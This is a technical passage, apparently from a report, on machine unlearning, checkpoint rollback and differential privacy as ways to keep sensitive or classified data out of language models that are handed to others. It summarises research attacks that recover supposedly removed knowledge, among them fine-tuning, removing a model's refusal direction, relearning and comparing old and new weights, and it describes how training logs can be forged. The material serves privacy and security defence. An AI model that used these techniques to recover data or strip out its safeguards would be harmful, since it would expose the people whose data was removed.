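Goel and colleagues, who could still identify supposedly forgotten records from a model's activations, also measured how much information remained. They trained two simple classifiers to recognise records from the forget set. One read the activations of the original model and the other those of the unlearned model, and training pushed the two towards the same answers. The information that both classifiers can use in this way is the residual knowledge:

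information in the original model = information that unlearning removed + residual knowledge

They measure it in bits. The most it can be is 1, because the classifiers answer a yes-or-no question. For a Llama model fine-tuned on profiles of fictional authors, they compared it with a standard score for how closely the unlearned model's output resembles a retrained model's:

| Method | Standard score (1 is best) | Residual knowledge in bits (0 is best) |
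|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Simplified NPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The retrained model is an important control because the classifiers would have done well on it too if they had only been recognising the authors from the text.

The researchers then attacked unlearned models in two ways, by fine-tuning them on harmless examples and by removing an internal direction associated with refusing to answer. Models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack. Across three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation with attack success of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A membership test predicted attack success less well, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44, respectively. A correlation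 of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in attack success, and 0.45 for about a fifth. An owner can therefore use residual knowledge to choose between unlearned versions of a model, but not to predict whether a given version will withstand an attack.

The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high score proves that unlearning failed, but the model may retain knowledge even when the score is low. This probably happens with RMU, which has the lowest residual knowledge score of the approximate methods. Deeb and Roger still recovered most of the facts it was supposed to remove, including fine-tuned ones. RMU scrambles the activations that the classifiers use as input, but the information may survive in weights that can produce it again after a little training. Deeb and Roger mention that classifiers do poorly on RMU models even though carefully worded prompts can still extract the knowledge.

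### Can anyone prove that a model has unlearned something?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can establish unlearning by examining a model's weights. A training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of records, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a hospital must remove a patient's letter but doesn't want to retrain its model. For each batch in its training log that contains the letter, it can search for a batch without the letter that has nearly the same average gradient, and log that one instead. An inspector who repeats each step will arrive at the next saved checkpoint, apart from the small differences that hardware causes anyway. The hospital then has a plausible record of training without the letter, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

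If training data with or without a particular letter can produce the same weights, then the weights alone don't determine whether a model has unlearned the letter. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a model's owner can only claim to have followed a particular procedure, and that an outsider has to be able to check that claim. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets a computer prove that it ran a given program correctly.

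*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) questions how easy forgery would be, proving that the set of suitable substitutes shrinks rapidly as the inspector tolerates less error, so a randomly chosen record will almost never work. But that result doesn't cover data designed for the purpose, and in the case Thudi and colleagues describe, the forger owns the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows their suggestion by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation took place without revealing the data. It includes defences against two known ways of finding substitute batches. Such proofs would suit classified training data, which an outside inspector may not be allowed to see.

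The objection is most serious when the owner has a reason to cheat, as a contractor might after promising to delete a client's files. An agency protecting its own secrets gains nothing by forging the log. The objection also doesn't weaken evidence that unlearning failed. If a recipient can extract the convoy's departure time from the weights, the secret has leaked, even if other data could have produced the same weights.

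### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, object that people use "unlearning" for both removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Most methods for generative models only suppress outputs, so the information may still be in the weights.

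Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, since a model retrained without one woman's letters may still infer her diagnosis from what it learned about similar patients. Bogen and colleagues also point out that somebody has to decide which data belongs in the forget set. The owner of an image model who wants to remove Spider-Man could delete the copyrighted pictures but might leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. An agency removing a secret operation from a model has the same problem with emails and travel bookings that mention it. The model can still work out the secret if the agency deletes too little, but deleting too much removes the skill the agency wanted.

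Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing information completely, since making it very hard to reach could be enough. They prefer removal as a goal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard the information was to reach. Experiments by Lee and colleagues also blur the distinction between removing information and suppressing it, because a student model that copies only the outputs of a suppressed model ends up much like one that never trained on the data.

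Neither reply deals with secrets that the model can infer from the remaining data. A retrained model would infer them too, so the unlearning has not failed, but the recipient still learns the diagnosis. The owner has to test for this separately, by questioning the model using the background information a recipient is likely to have.

### When the recipient will hold the weights

If any of these tests recovers the secret, the owner should not hand over the weights. A pass rules out only the attacks the tester tried. A recipient who also has the version from before unlearning can compare the two to find out what the owner removed.

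Relearning is the most informative of these tests when weights are being transferred, but even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Deeb and Roger tested each method on two groups of 157 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. On four-choice questions, a model that has recovered a share s of the facts will score 25% + 75% × s. A score of exactly 25% could therefore mean that the model has recovered about 7% of the facts, or nearly 60 of the 785 in their full set. A recipient may also know more related facts than the tester used, or train the model for longer.

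Only exact or certified unlearning supports a claim about attacks that nobody has tried, and only if the owner can show that the procedure ran as described and that the forget set was complete. If a heuristic method passes every test, the owner has some reason to keep offering the model as a service, because the owner can still fix a problem discovered later. Passing the tests is a weak reason to give away the weights, especially since the owner of a fine-tuned model can often go back to a base model that never contained the secret.

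## Retraining from a checkpoint made before the sensitive data

An owner who doubts that unlearning worked can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the sensitive data reached the training computers, using only data the recipient may see. The checkpoint can't depend on the sensitive data, so if nothing derived from that data enters the new training run, the rebuilt model can't contain it. This is exact unlearning. The argument applies both to facts in the data and to membership (whether a given record was used in training), and it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Under the inheritance rule, the rebuilt model carries only the restrictions on the permitted data.

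The reasoning is sound, but it rests on claims about files and records, and those claims can be wrong.

### The checkpoint and its records

Suppose an agency downloads a public model in January, fine-tunes it on unclassified manuals in March and continues training on Secret reports in June. It could roll back to the January or March version. The January version is easy to verify, because anyone can download the public model again and compare the hashes. Only the agency can vouch for the March version, and a folder labelled "March" might contain the June weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a dishonest developer can fake a training history by presenting the finished weights as the starting point.

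The agency can rule this out by computing a hash of the checkpoint on the day it saves it, signing the hash and giving a copy to somebody outside the team. A matching hash in July shows that nobody has changed the file since March. A reviewer also needs a complete list of the data the agency had trained on by March, because the hash doesn't show what that data was.

Such a list can have unintended gaps. The contents of a June report may have reached the training computers in February, in a draft or an email that somebody filed with the manuals. Searching the permitted data for the report's final wording isn't enough, because Liu and colleagues found that models can learn a passage from near-copies. The agency also has to restart with a fresh optimiser state or the one from March, because the June state contains averages computed from the Secret reports.

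If the agency mixed secret and unclassified documents in a single run, the last checkpoint made before any secret data may be the public model. An agency that expects to need a rollback should therefore train on the restricted data last. The restricted version may then leak more, because Hayes and colleagues found that records used late in pretraining were easier to detect. However, that version is supposed to stay inside the security boundary.

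### Text that the restricted model wrote

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. An agency might use its restricted model to write 10,000 summaries of public news, check that none contains a secret, and add them to the clean training run. The rebuilt model might still pick up information from the sensitive data through these summaries, even though it started from a clean checkpoint.

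Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to answer as if it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers, fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the student for its favourite animal. When the animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

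The effect fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instructions that had preceded every training example. It also depended on the size of the adapter, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is a side effect of adapter training and an unreliable way to transmit anything.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree in part. They produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights. They also tested teachers and students that were different models, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference:

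| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first row is the closest to a rollback, because the restricted model was fine-tuned from the checkpoint that the owner wants to retrain. Using the restricted model as the teacher for that checkpoint therefore creates the best conditions for transfer.

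Reading the examples would not reveal the problem. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways to prevent the transfer require knowing which trait is involved. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for a known trait may miss these others.

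These experiments show a liking for wolves passing through lists of numbers, but none shows a specific fact, such as a convoy's departure time, doing so. There is better evidence that a student model can reveal which examples its teacher was trained on. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher on one set of images and a student only on the teacher's predictions for other images. They then used a version of LiRA to find out which images the teacher had trained on. For 5% of the teacher's images, attacking the student instead of the teacher lowered the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. In one case, predictions on ten other images revealed with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Most of the ten images didn't show birds, but they had similar red colours.

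Language models have a similar weakness. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examines student models that write their own text and learn from the teacher's token probabilities for it. These students revealed which private records the teacher had used to supervise them, even when their loss on the reference answers gave little sign of it. An owner who checked only that loss could easily conclude that no information about the records had passed to the student.

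The clean run therefore has to exclude text, labels and scores that the restricted model produced, as well as data that it only selected. If the agency had the restricted model rank public news articles by relevance and trained on the top 10,000, the rebuilt model's training data might include far more articles about one port than a random selection would. The training log should record which models wrote, graded or filtered each file.

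Training settings are a much smaller channel. Suppose engineers tried 64 combinations of learning rate and number of passes while training on the Secret reports, and want to reuse the best one. That choice conveys at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, less than a two-digit code. This limit applies only if the engineers drew up the 64 options without using the secret data. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is a greater risk. If engineers built its vocabulary from the reports, the codename might appear there as a single token that anyone could read.

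### Making a rollback cheap

If only one adapter was trained on the sensitive data, the owner can roll back by deleting that adapter. Usually, though, the adapter was also trained on harmless, useful data, and the owner would like to keep what the model learned from it.

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) suggest training a separate adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules. For each question, a selector picks the most relevant adapter that the user is allowed to use. In a hospital, for example, a cardiologist's question about costs could draw on patient records, while the same question from the finance office would draw only on payroll and supply records. To transfer the model across a security boundary, the owner could send the base model with only the permitted adapters.

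To delete a document, the owner retrains only the adapter for that document's group. Fleshman and colleagues found that this could be up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection. They tested it on four models with about seven billion weights each, using pages from 21 websites. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is lower when predictions are better. On the deleted documents, perplexity rose from between 1.4 and 2.9 to between 11.9 and 25.8 after retraining.

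The system's selector chose the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, and combining two or three adapters usually gave much worse predictions than using one. Engineers also fit the selector to sample documents from every group, including restricted groups, so the owner has to refit it before sending it anywhere.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses larger modules. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router decides which modules process each token. Each data owner freezes a public model and trains one new module alongside it on private data. The owners don't have to pool their data, and anyone can later remove a dataset by deleting its module and that module's router entry. When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

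The router entry must be removed too, because it starts as an average of numerical summaries of the private documents. An optional step to improve the router makes clean removal harder. In this step, a data owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and engineers then tune all the router entries together on those public documents. This may leave a trace of the private data in the other entries, so the owner should repeat the tuning without the removed dataset.

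A module left in the model carries the same risks as any other fine-tuned weights. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 documents from the data behind their mathematics module, with ten attempts per document. They recovered 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on that data, 0.7% from the combined model with the module included, and 0.1% from a model not trained on it. They recommend differential privacy for any module trained on sensitive data.

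*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) describes SISA, an older method that works without groups. SISA divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. It also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. If the unwanted record is in a shard's eighth slice, only that shard's model needs retraining without the record, starting from the checkpoint made after the seventh slice.

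With 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining on at most 5% of the data. The advantage shrinks as deletions accumulate. If k records fall at random into S shards, then on average:

share of shards to retrain = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

| Records deleted at once | Share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Handling 20 requests one at a time would be even worse, since retraining on 5% of the data 20 times adds up to the whole dataset. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests to several shards among the method's limitations.

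Random placement suits a company that can't predict which customers will ask it to delete their data, but an agency often knows in advance which documents are sensitive. If 200 reports mention the same codename, random placement would almost certainly put some in each of 20 shards, and removing them would mean retraining every shard's model. If the agency put them all in one shard, it would have to retrain only that shard's model, or 5% of the total. It could also retrain nothing and send the recipient only the models for the other 19 shards.

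Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, which can make it less accurate. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs other techniques on complex ones, such as transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on something else. Fine-tuning a public language model is already a form of transfer learning. The larger drawback may be having to run 20 models to answer each question.

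### Showing where a model came from

A recipient who wasn't present during training needs a way to check the owner's account. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer hand over the training data, code and checkpoints, and a verifier then run three kinds of test.

The first test fixes the order of the data. The developer hashes every document and derives from these hashes the random seed that shuffles them. Changing a single character produces a completely different order, so a developer can't choose substitute batches afterwards, which the forgery that Thudi and colleagues describe relies on. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so in the second test the verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the documents that supposedly came just before it. Sampling 1% of the data is enough, and the first two tests together add about 1.3% to the computation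 of the original run. In the third test, the verifier repeats suspicious stretches of training and compares the weights.

In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the tests exposed a false history that joined two separate training runs. But they are weakest at detecting the sensitive data that a rollback is supposed to exclude. A verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that the developer never disclosed. Repeating a stretch of training revealed secret additions when they made up 5% of the data in that stretch and came from a different kind of source. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection, so a developer could probably add one secret report unnoticed.

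Their method also requires the verifier to see all the training data, which rules it out for many commercial models. This is not a problem after a rollback, because the new run uses only data that the recipient may see. The recipient can therefore repeat the entire run if the owner makes it exactly reproducible. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. If a recipient starts from the public model, trains on the permitted documents and gets an identical file, the training examples cannot have included a secret report. The recipient still has to ask who wrote and selected the documents.

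A recipient who has repeated the whole run has no need of the owner's file, so most audits will check only a sample of steps. Xia and colleagues have the developer seal the records before the auditor draws the sample at random. If an auditor picks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking at least one bad step is:

| Bad steps among 200 | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
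| 10 | 41% |

The true detection rate can be higher, since the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint before a picked step and may pass through a bad step on the way. Even so, if only one step is bad, the auditor would have to pick 190 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of picking it.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a bad step by focusing on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. They calculated how many steps an auditor would have to check for at least a 90% chance of including a bad one, then timed audits of that size on a training run with no cheating. With samples sized to catch two kinds of secret change to the learning rate, the targeted audits took 49% and 67% less time than audits that picked steps uniformly at random. With a sample sized to catch skipped updates, which rarely look unusual, the targeted audit took 38% longer. Checking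 a sample of steps therefore gives good evidence against widespread cheating but little evidence about any single document.

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the developer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the computer's operating system can't tamper with. It can prove to an outsider which program it is running, through a procedure called attestation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the widely available versions are in ordinary processors, often making them impractical for training a whole large model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer trains at full speed on normal hardware and records hashes along the way, and the sealed area later recomputes selected parts. Graphics processors with built-in protection are beginning to appear.

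Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for trust or disclosure, but they are still very slow for training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, 200 steps would take 50 hours, and language models are far larger. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses. The main calculations take under a minute for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, but the result doesn't show what the model trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to tie a fine-tuned model to a declared dataset, and mentions attested hardware as a complement where proofs are incomplete or require too much computation.

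### Deletion orders and erasure requests

Regulators sometimes require a company to destroy a model because of the data it was trained on. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in its 2021 order against Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to destroy any model developed wholly or partly with the pictures, and confirm this in a sworn statement. The FTC imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over data from children, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

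Under the orders, as under the inheritance rule, use of the data is enough, so nobody had to show that a photograph could be extracted from these models. A company with good records and a checkpoint from before it used the data could comply and keep its earlier work. Without them, it might have to start again.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, takes a more flexible approach to requests to erase personal data. According to its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the right to erasure can extend to a model that isn't anonymous. CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy and lets companies handle several requests in one periodic retraining, which would also suit SISA. A company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. Until the next retraining, it can filter the model's output.

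CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the company. The developer of a large language model may in principle refuse to remove a public figure's official functions from the model, because retraining would be very expensive. An insurer whose model reveals how much a customer received for a claim must in principle offer a solution. CNIL also doesn't require a company that can no longer identify the people in its training data to keep that data just for possible retraining. Deleting the data gives those people some protection, but the company can then no longer roll back the model and rebuild it.

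After retraining, the company has to give its users the new version, and CNIL encourages the company to get them to delete or replace the old one.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Someone who has both the old model and the retrained one can use the retrained model to extract the removed data from the old one. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a dataset, then fine-tuned the original models again without a tenth of the data. Their attack chooses tokens with the same kind of score that Brzozowski and colleagues use to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Wu and colleagues use the retrained model as the base, so the score exaggerates whatever the old model learned from the removed data. They also exclude tokens to which the old model assigns very low probability, which keeps the text coherent.

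For the news articles, the attacker already had the first half of each passage. For the medical records, which the researchers had invented, the attacker had details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The table gives the share of passages that the attack completed exactly:

| Data | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
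| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Medical records | 0% | 14% | 21% |

Adding unrelated data to the new model's training set hardly helped, even at ten times the amount removed. Adding noise to the training steps weakened the attack, but enough noise to largely stop it left the model barely better than before fine-tuning.

These results are consistent with the argument for rollback, since the new model alone revealed almost nothing. They apply to recipients who already have the old version or have saved its token probabilities. If a hospital has shared a model and later withdraws one patient's letters, publishing the retrained version may expose that patient more than doing nothing would. An agency whose restricted model has never left its own network doesn't face this risk from outsiders, but it may face it from its own staff if people who can query the restricted model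 aren't allowed to read all of its training data.

### What a rollback throws away

Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes the skills a model learned from the sensitive data as well as the secrets. The FlexOlmo results give some idea of how much performance an owner can lose. The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, while the public model it was built from averaged 42.4. In mathematics, the scores were 48.5 and 8.2. A developer who had to withdraw every private dataset would be left with the public model's scores.

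How much usefulness the model loses depends on how much of the useful data is also sensitive. If three reports out of a thousand are too secret for the recipient, retraining on the other 997 should give nearly the same model. The hospital would lose more, because its model learned to assign diagnosis codes from the letters the hospital must protect. If every training document is sensitive, the only clean checkpoint is the public base model, which the other hospital could have downloaded itself.

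An owner can try to rebuild the skill from substitutes, such as published case reports or examples that staff write from scratch. Morris and colleagues showed that well-chosen public text can teach part of a skill, but they used the fine-tuned weights to choose the text. An owner who did the same would be using the restricted model to select the training data, and could no longer argue that the new model had no connection with the secrets.

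## Differential privacy: limiting what training can retain

An owner who needs to keep what a model learns from sensitive data can limit how much the model learns from each record during training. Differential privacy is a mathematical form of this limit. It lets a model learn what thousands of discharge letters have in common while learning very little that is specific to any one letter. The owner has to use differential privacy from the start of training, because it is a property of the training procedure and nobody can add it to finished weights or confirm it by inspecting them.

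### The definition

Certified unlearning limits the difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, applies the same inequality to two training runs, one with a certain record in the dataset and one without it. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every dataset, every record and every possible outcome:

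probability with the record ≤ e^ε × (probability without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. An outcome can be anything someone could observe or compute from the model, such as "the model prints this phone number". A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε and δ are both zero, no record has any effect and the model learns nothing.

The number δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. A hospital that published one of 10,000 patients' letters at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because each patient's letter would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being published. Researchers therefore usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

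The guarantee still holds if a recipient compresses the weights, trains them further, subtracts the base model or does anything else that doesn't involve going back to the original training data. But privacy losses add up across releases. If a hospital trains two models on the same letters with ε = 2 each, the limit for somebody who holds both is ε = 4.

### Clipping and noise

The standard training method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

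1. Pick a batch at random, giving each record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record, instead of one for the whole batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer than that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.
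6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

In symbols, step 3 is:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

Suppose C is 1 and a letter about a rare disease has a gradient of length 5. Clipping shrinks that gradient to length 1, but leaves a routine letter's gradient of length 0.8 unchanged. With σ at 1, the noise in any one direction is typically about as large as the most that one letter can contribute. If the gradients of 1,000 letters in a batch point in the same direction, they add up to as much as 1,000, while the noise stays at about 1. So the model can learn what many letters share, and private training works best with very large batches.

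Programs that track the total ε over thousands of training steps use tighter bounds than simply adding up each step's ε, which would give a total too large to be useful. They also take into account that outsiders don't know which steps used a given record. The total has to include every stage that uses the data. In *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), a medical chat model was trained on patients' conversations in three stages, and its ε is the sum of the values for all three.

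The total covers the result of every step, so the guarantee also applies to saved checkpoints and the optimiser state, which the program computes from the noisy gradients. It doesn't apply to a training log that records the loss on real letters.

### What the limit means for a membership test

Let the outcome be that a membership test flags a record. Its probability is the true-positive rate with the record in the training data and the false-positive rate without it, so the definition gives:

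true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (false-positive rate) + δ

The table ignores δ, which is normally tiny.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows more than 100%. The exchanged version of the inequality gives 99.97%, which is hardly a limit.

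Under differential privacy, a positive membership test can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most about e^ε. If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a woman's letter was in the data, a positive test on a model with ε = 2 can raise that to at most 45%. A positive result from the medical membership test by Niu and colleagues, on a model trained without such a limit, would raise it to about 85%. The limit applies even if the attacker holds the weights, knows every other training record and uses a method that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that failed attacks on a model cannot establish.

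The same inequality limits extraction, where even a large ε can be useful. Suppose one letter contains a random eight-digit code. Somebody without the model has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing it. With ε = 8, access to the model can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 34,000, plus δ. A convoy's departure time is much harder to protect if the only options are dawn, noon and midnight, because a guess without the model is already right a third of the time. Even with ε = 2, an attacker with the model could be right up to 91% of the time.

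### One secret in ten documents

The definition protects one record, and the owner decides what counts as a record. This choice, the unit of protection, matters as much as ε. If a codename appears in ten reports and the unit is one report, hiding the codename means hiding the effect of all ten. Each can change the odds by a factor of e^ε, so together they can change them by e^(10ε). The general formula for k records, which Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) give in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, is:

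ε for the group = k × ε

δ for the group = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2 and ten reports, the group's ε is 20, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 485 million. If δ is 1/100,000 for one report, the formula gives a δ above 1 for the group, so it guarantees nothing. Tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD, but the protection they guarantee also weakens as the number of copies grows.

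Google's VaultGemma, an openly available model with a billion weights, illustrates the problem. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The program split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies, the general formula gives an ε of 14. The guarantee also does not cover the tokeniser, which Google built without differential privacy.

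In a post announcing the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They add that protecting whole users would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users.

Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that such a sample mostly misses the text a model is most likely to memorise. They instead tested models on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9%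 for Google's larger Gemma 2 2B.

Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's training data and ran no comparison on unseen text, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable wording. But one completion was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which no model could produce without having seen it. Google's guarantee was never meant to hide text that occurs many times, so this result doesn't contradict it. Still, an owner who reads only "ε = 2" on a model's label could be badly wrong about what the model will reproduce.

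Medical models can have the same gap. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on chest X-rays with ε = 2, where one record is one image. A patient with ten X-rays gets much weaker protection than a patient with one. The guarantee also covers only the 263,424 weights that the researchers trained, not what the rest of the model had already learned.

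### Secrets spread across an organisation's files

Bhatt and colleagues object that, because of this weakness, a company can't protect whole groups of related files without ruining the model. They add that the method permits some leakage even for a single record and that engineers often have to choose a large ε to keep the model useful.

An owner can choose a larger unit to protect. The program can average the gradients of everything one person wrote and clip the average, instead of clipping each document's gradient. The guarantee then covers the person, however many documents they wrote. The same method works for a project or an intelligence source.

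Documents often concern more than one person, though. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the example of Alice writing to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the email counts only as Alice's, nothing protects Bob. They therefore assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, then select emails so that nobody appears in more than a fixed number. Suppose there are five emails:

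- Alice and Bob
- Alice, Bob and Carol
- Bob and Dan
- Bob and Carol
- Carol and Dan

With a limit of two per person, the program can train on the first, fourth and fifth emails. The guarantee holds even if every email Bob sent or received mentioned his surgery. It protects the contents of the emails but not the record of who wrote to whom, which is assumed to be public. The selection also favours emails with few recipients, so the model trains on an unrepresentative sample.

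An agency could assign each report to every operation it concerns, but someone would first have to identify those operations. If nobody connects a file on a fuel delivery with the operation it supplied, the guarantee for that operation won't cover the file. Choosing a forget set for unlearning has the same problem.

Larger units also mean fewer units. Suppose an agency has a thousand reports on 20 operations, protects each operation as a unit, and trains an adapter with 8.4 million weights. In one step, the 20 operations can together move the weights by at most 20 × C. With σ at 1, the noise moves them by about 2,900 × C, so the adapter would learn very little. Bhatt and colleagues are therefore largely right about an organisation with a few big secrets. Their objection is weaker for a hospital with 50,000 patients, where each patient can be a unit.

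Even with many units, the loss in model quality varies with the data. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, protecting each sender. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity (lower is better) was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On book summaries, with each book as a unit, perplexity rose only from 25.6 without differential privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

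Whatever unit it protects, differential privacy doesn't hide patterns across the whole dataset, such as a clinic's speciality, because training is meant to learn them.

### The cost in accuracy

Private fine-tuning still often makes a language model much less useful, according to *DP-SelFT* (2026). Dufour and Duncan (2025) ran the experiment closest to the hospital's diagnosis-coding model, reported in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*. They trained models with a billion weights to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, and compared three private methods. The first applied DP-SGD to the model directly. In the second, a larger private model wrote artificial summaries to train the small one. The third added another private model to label those summaries, and the writing and labeling models shared the permitted ε.

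The scores combine the share of assigned codes that were correct with the share of correct codes that the model found. A perfect score is 1, and the model trained without differential privacy scored 0.52.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD directly | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Artificial summaries | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Artificial summaries and labels | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

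Text from a restricted model would normally contaminate a clean training run, but it is acceptable here because the teachers' guarantee covers all their output. Even the best private model scored only 63% as high as the ordinary model, a large loss for a hospital that wants reliable codes. Dufour and Duncan's membership tests did no better than guessing on the private models, but they scored only 0.57 on the ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. So most of the protection the hospital gains is against stronger attacks than these.

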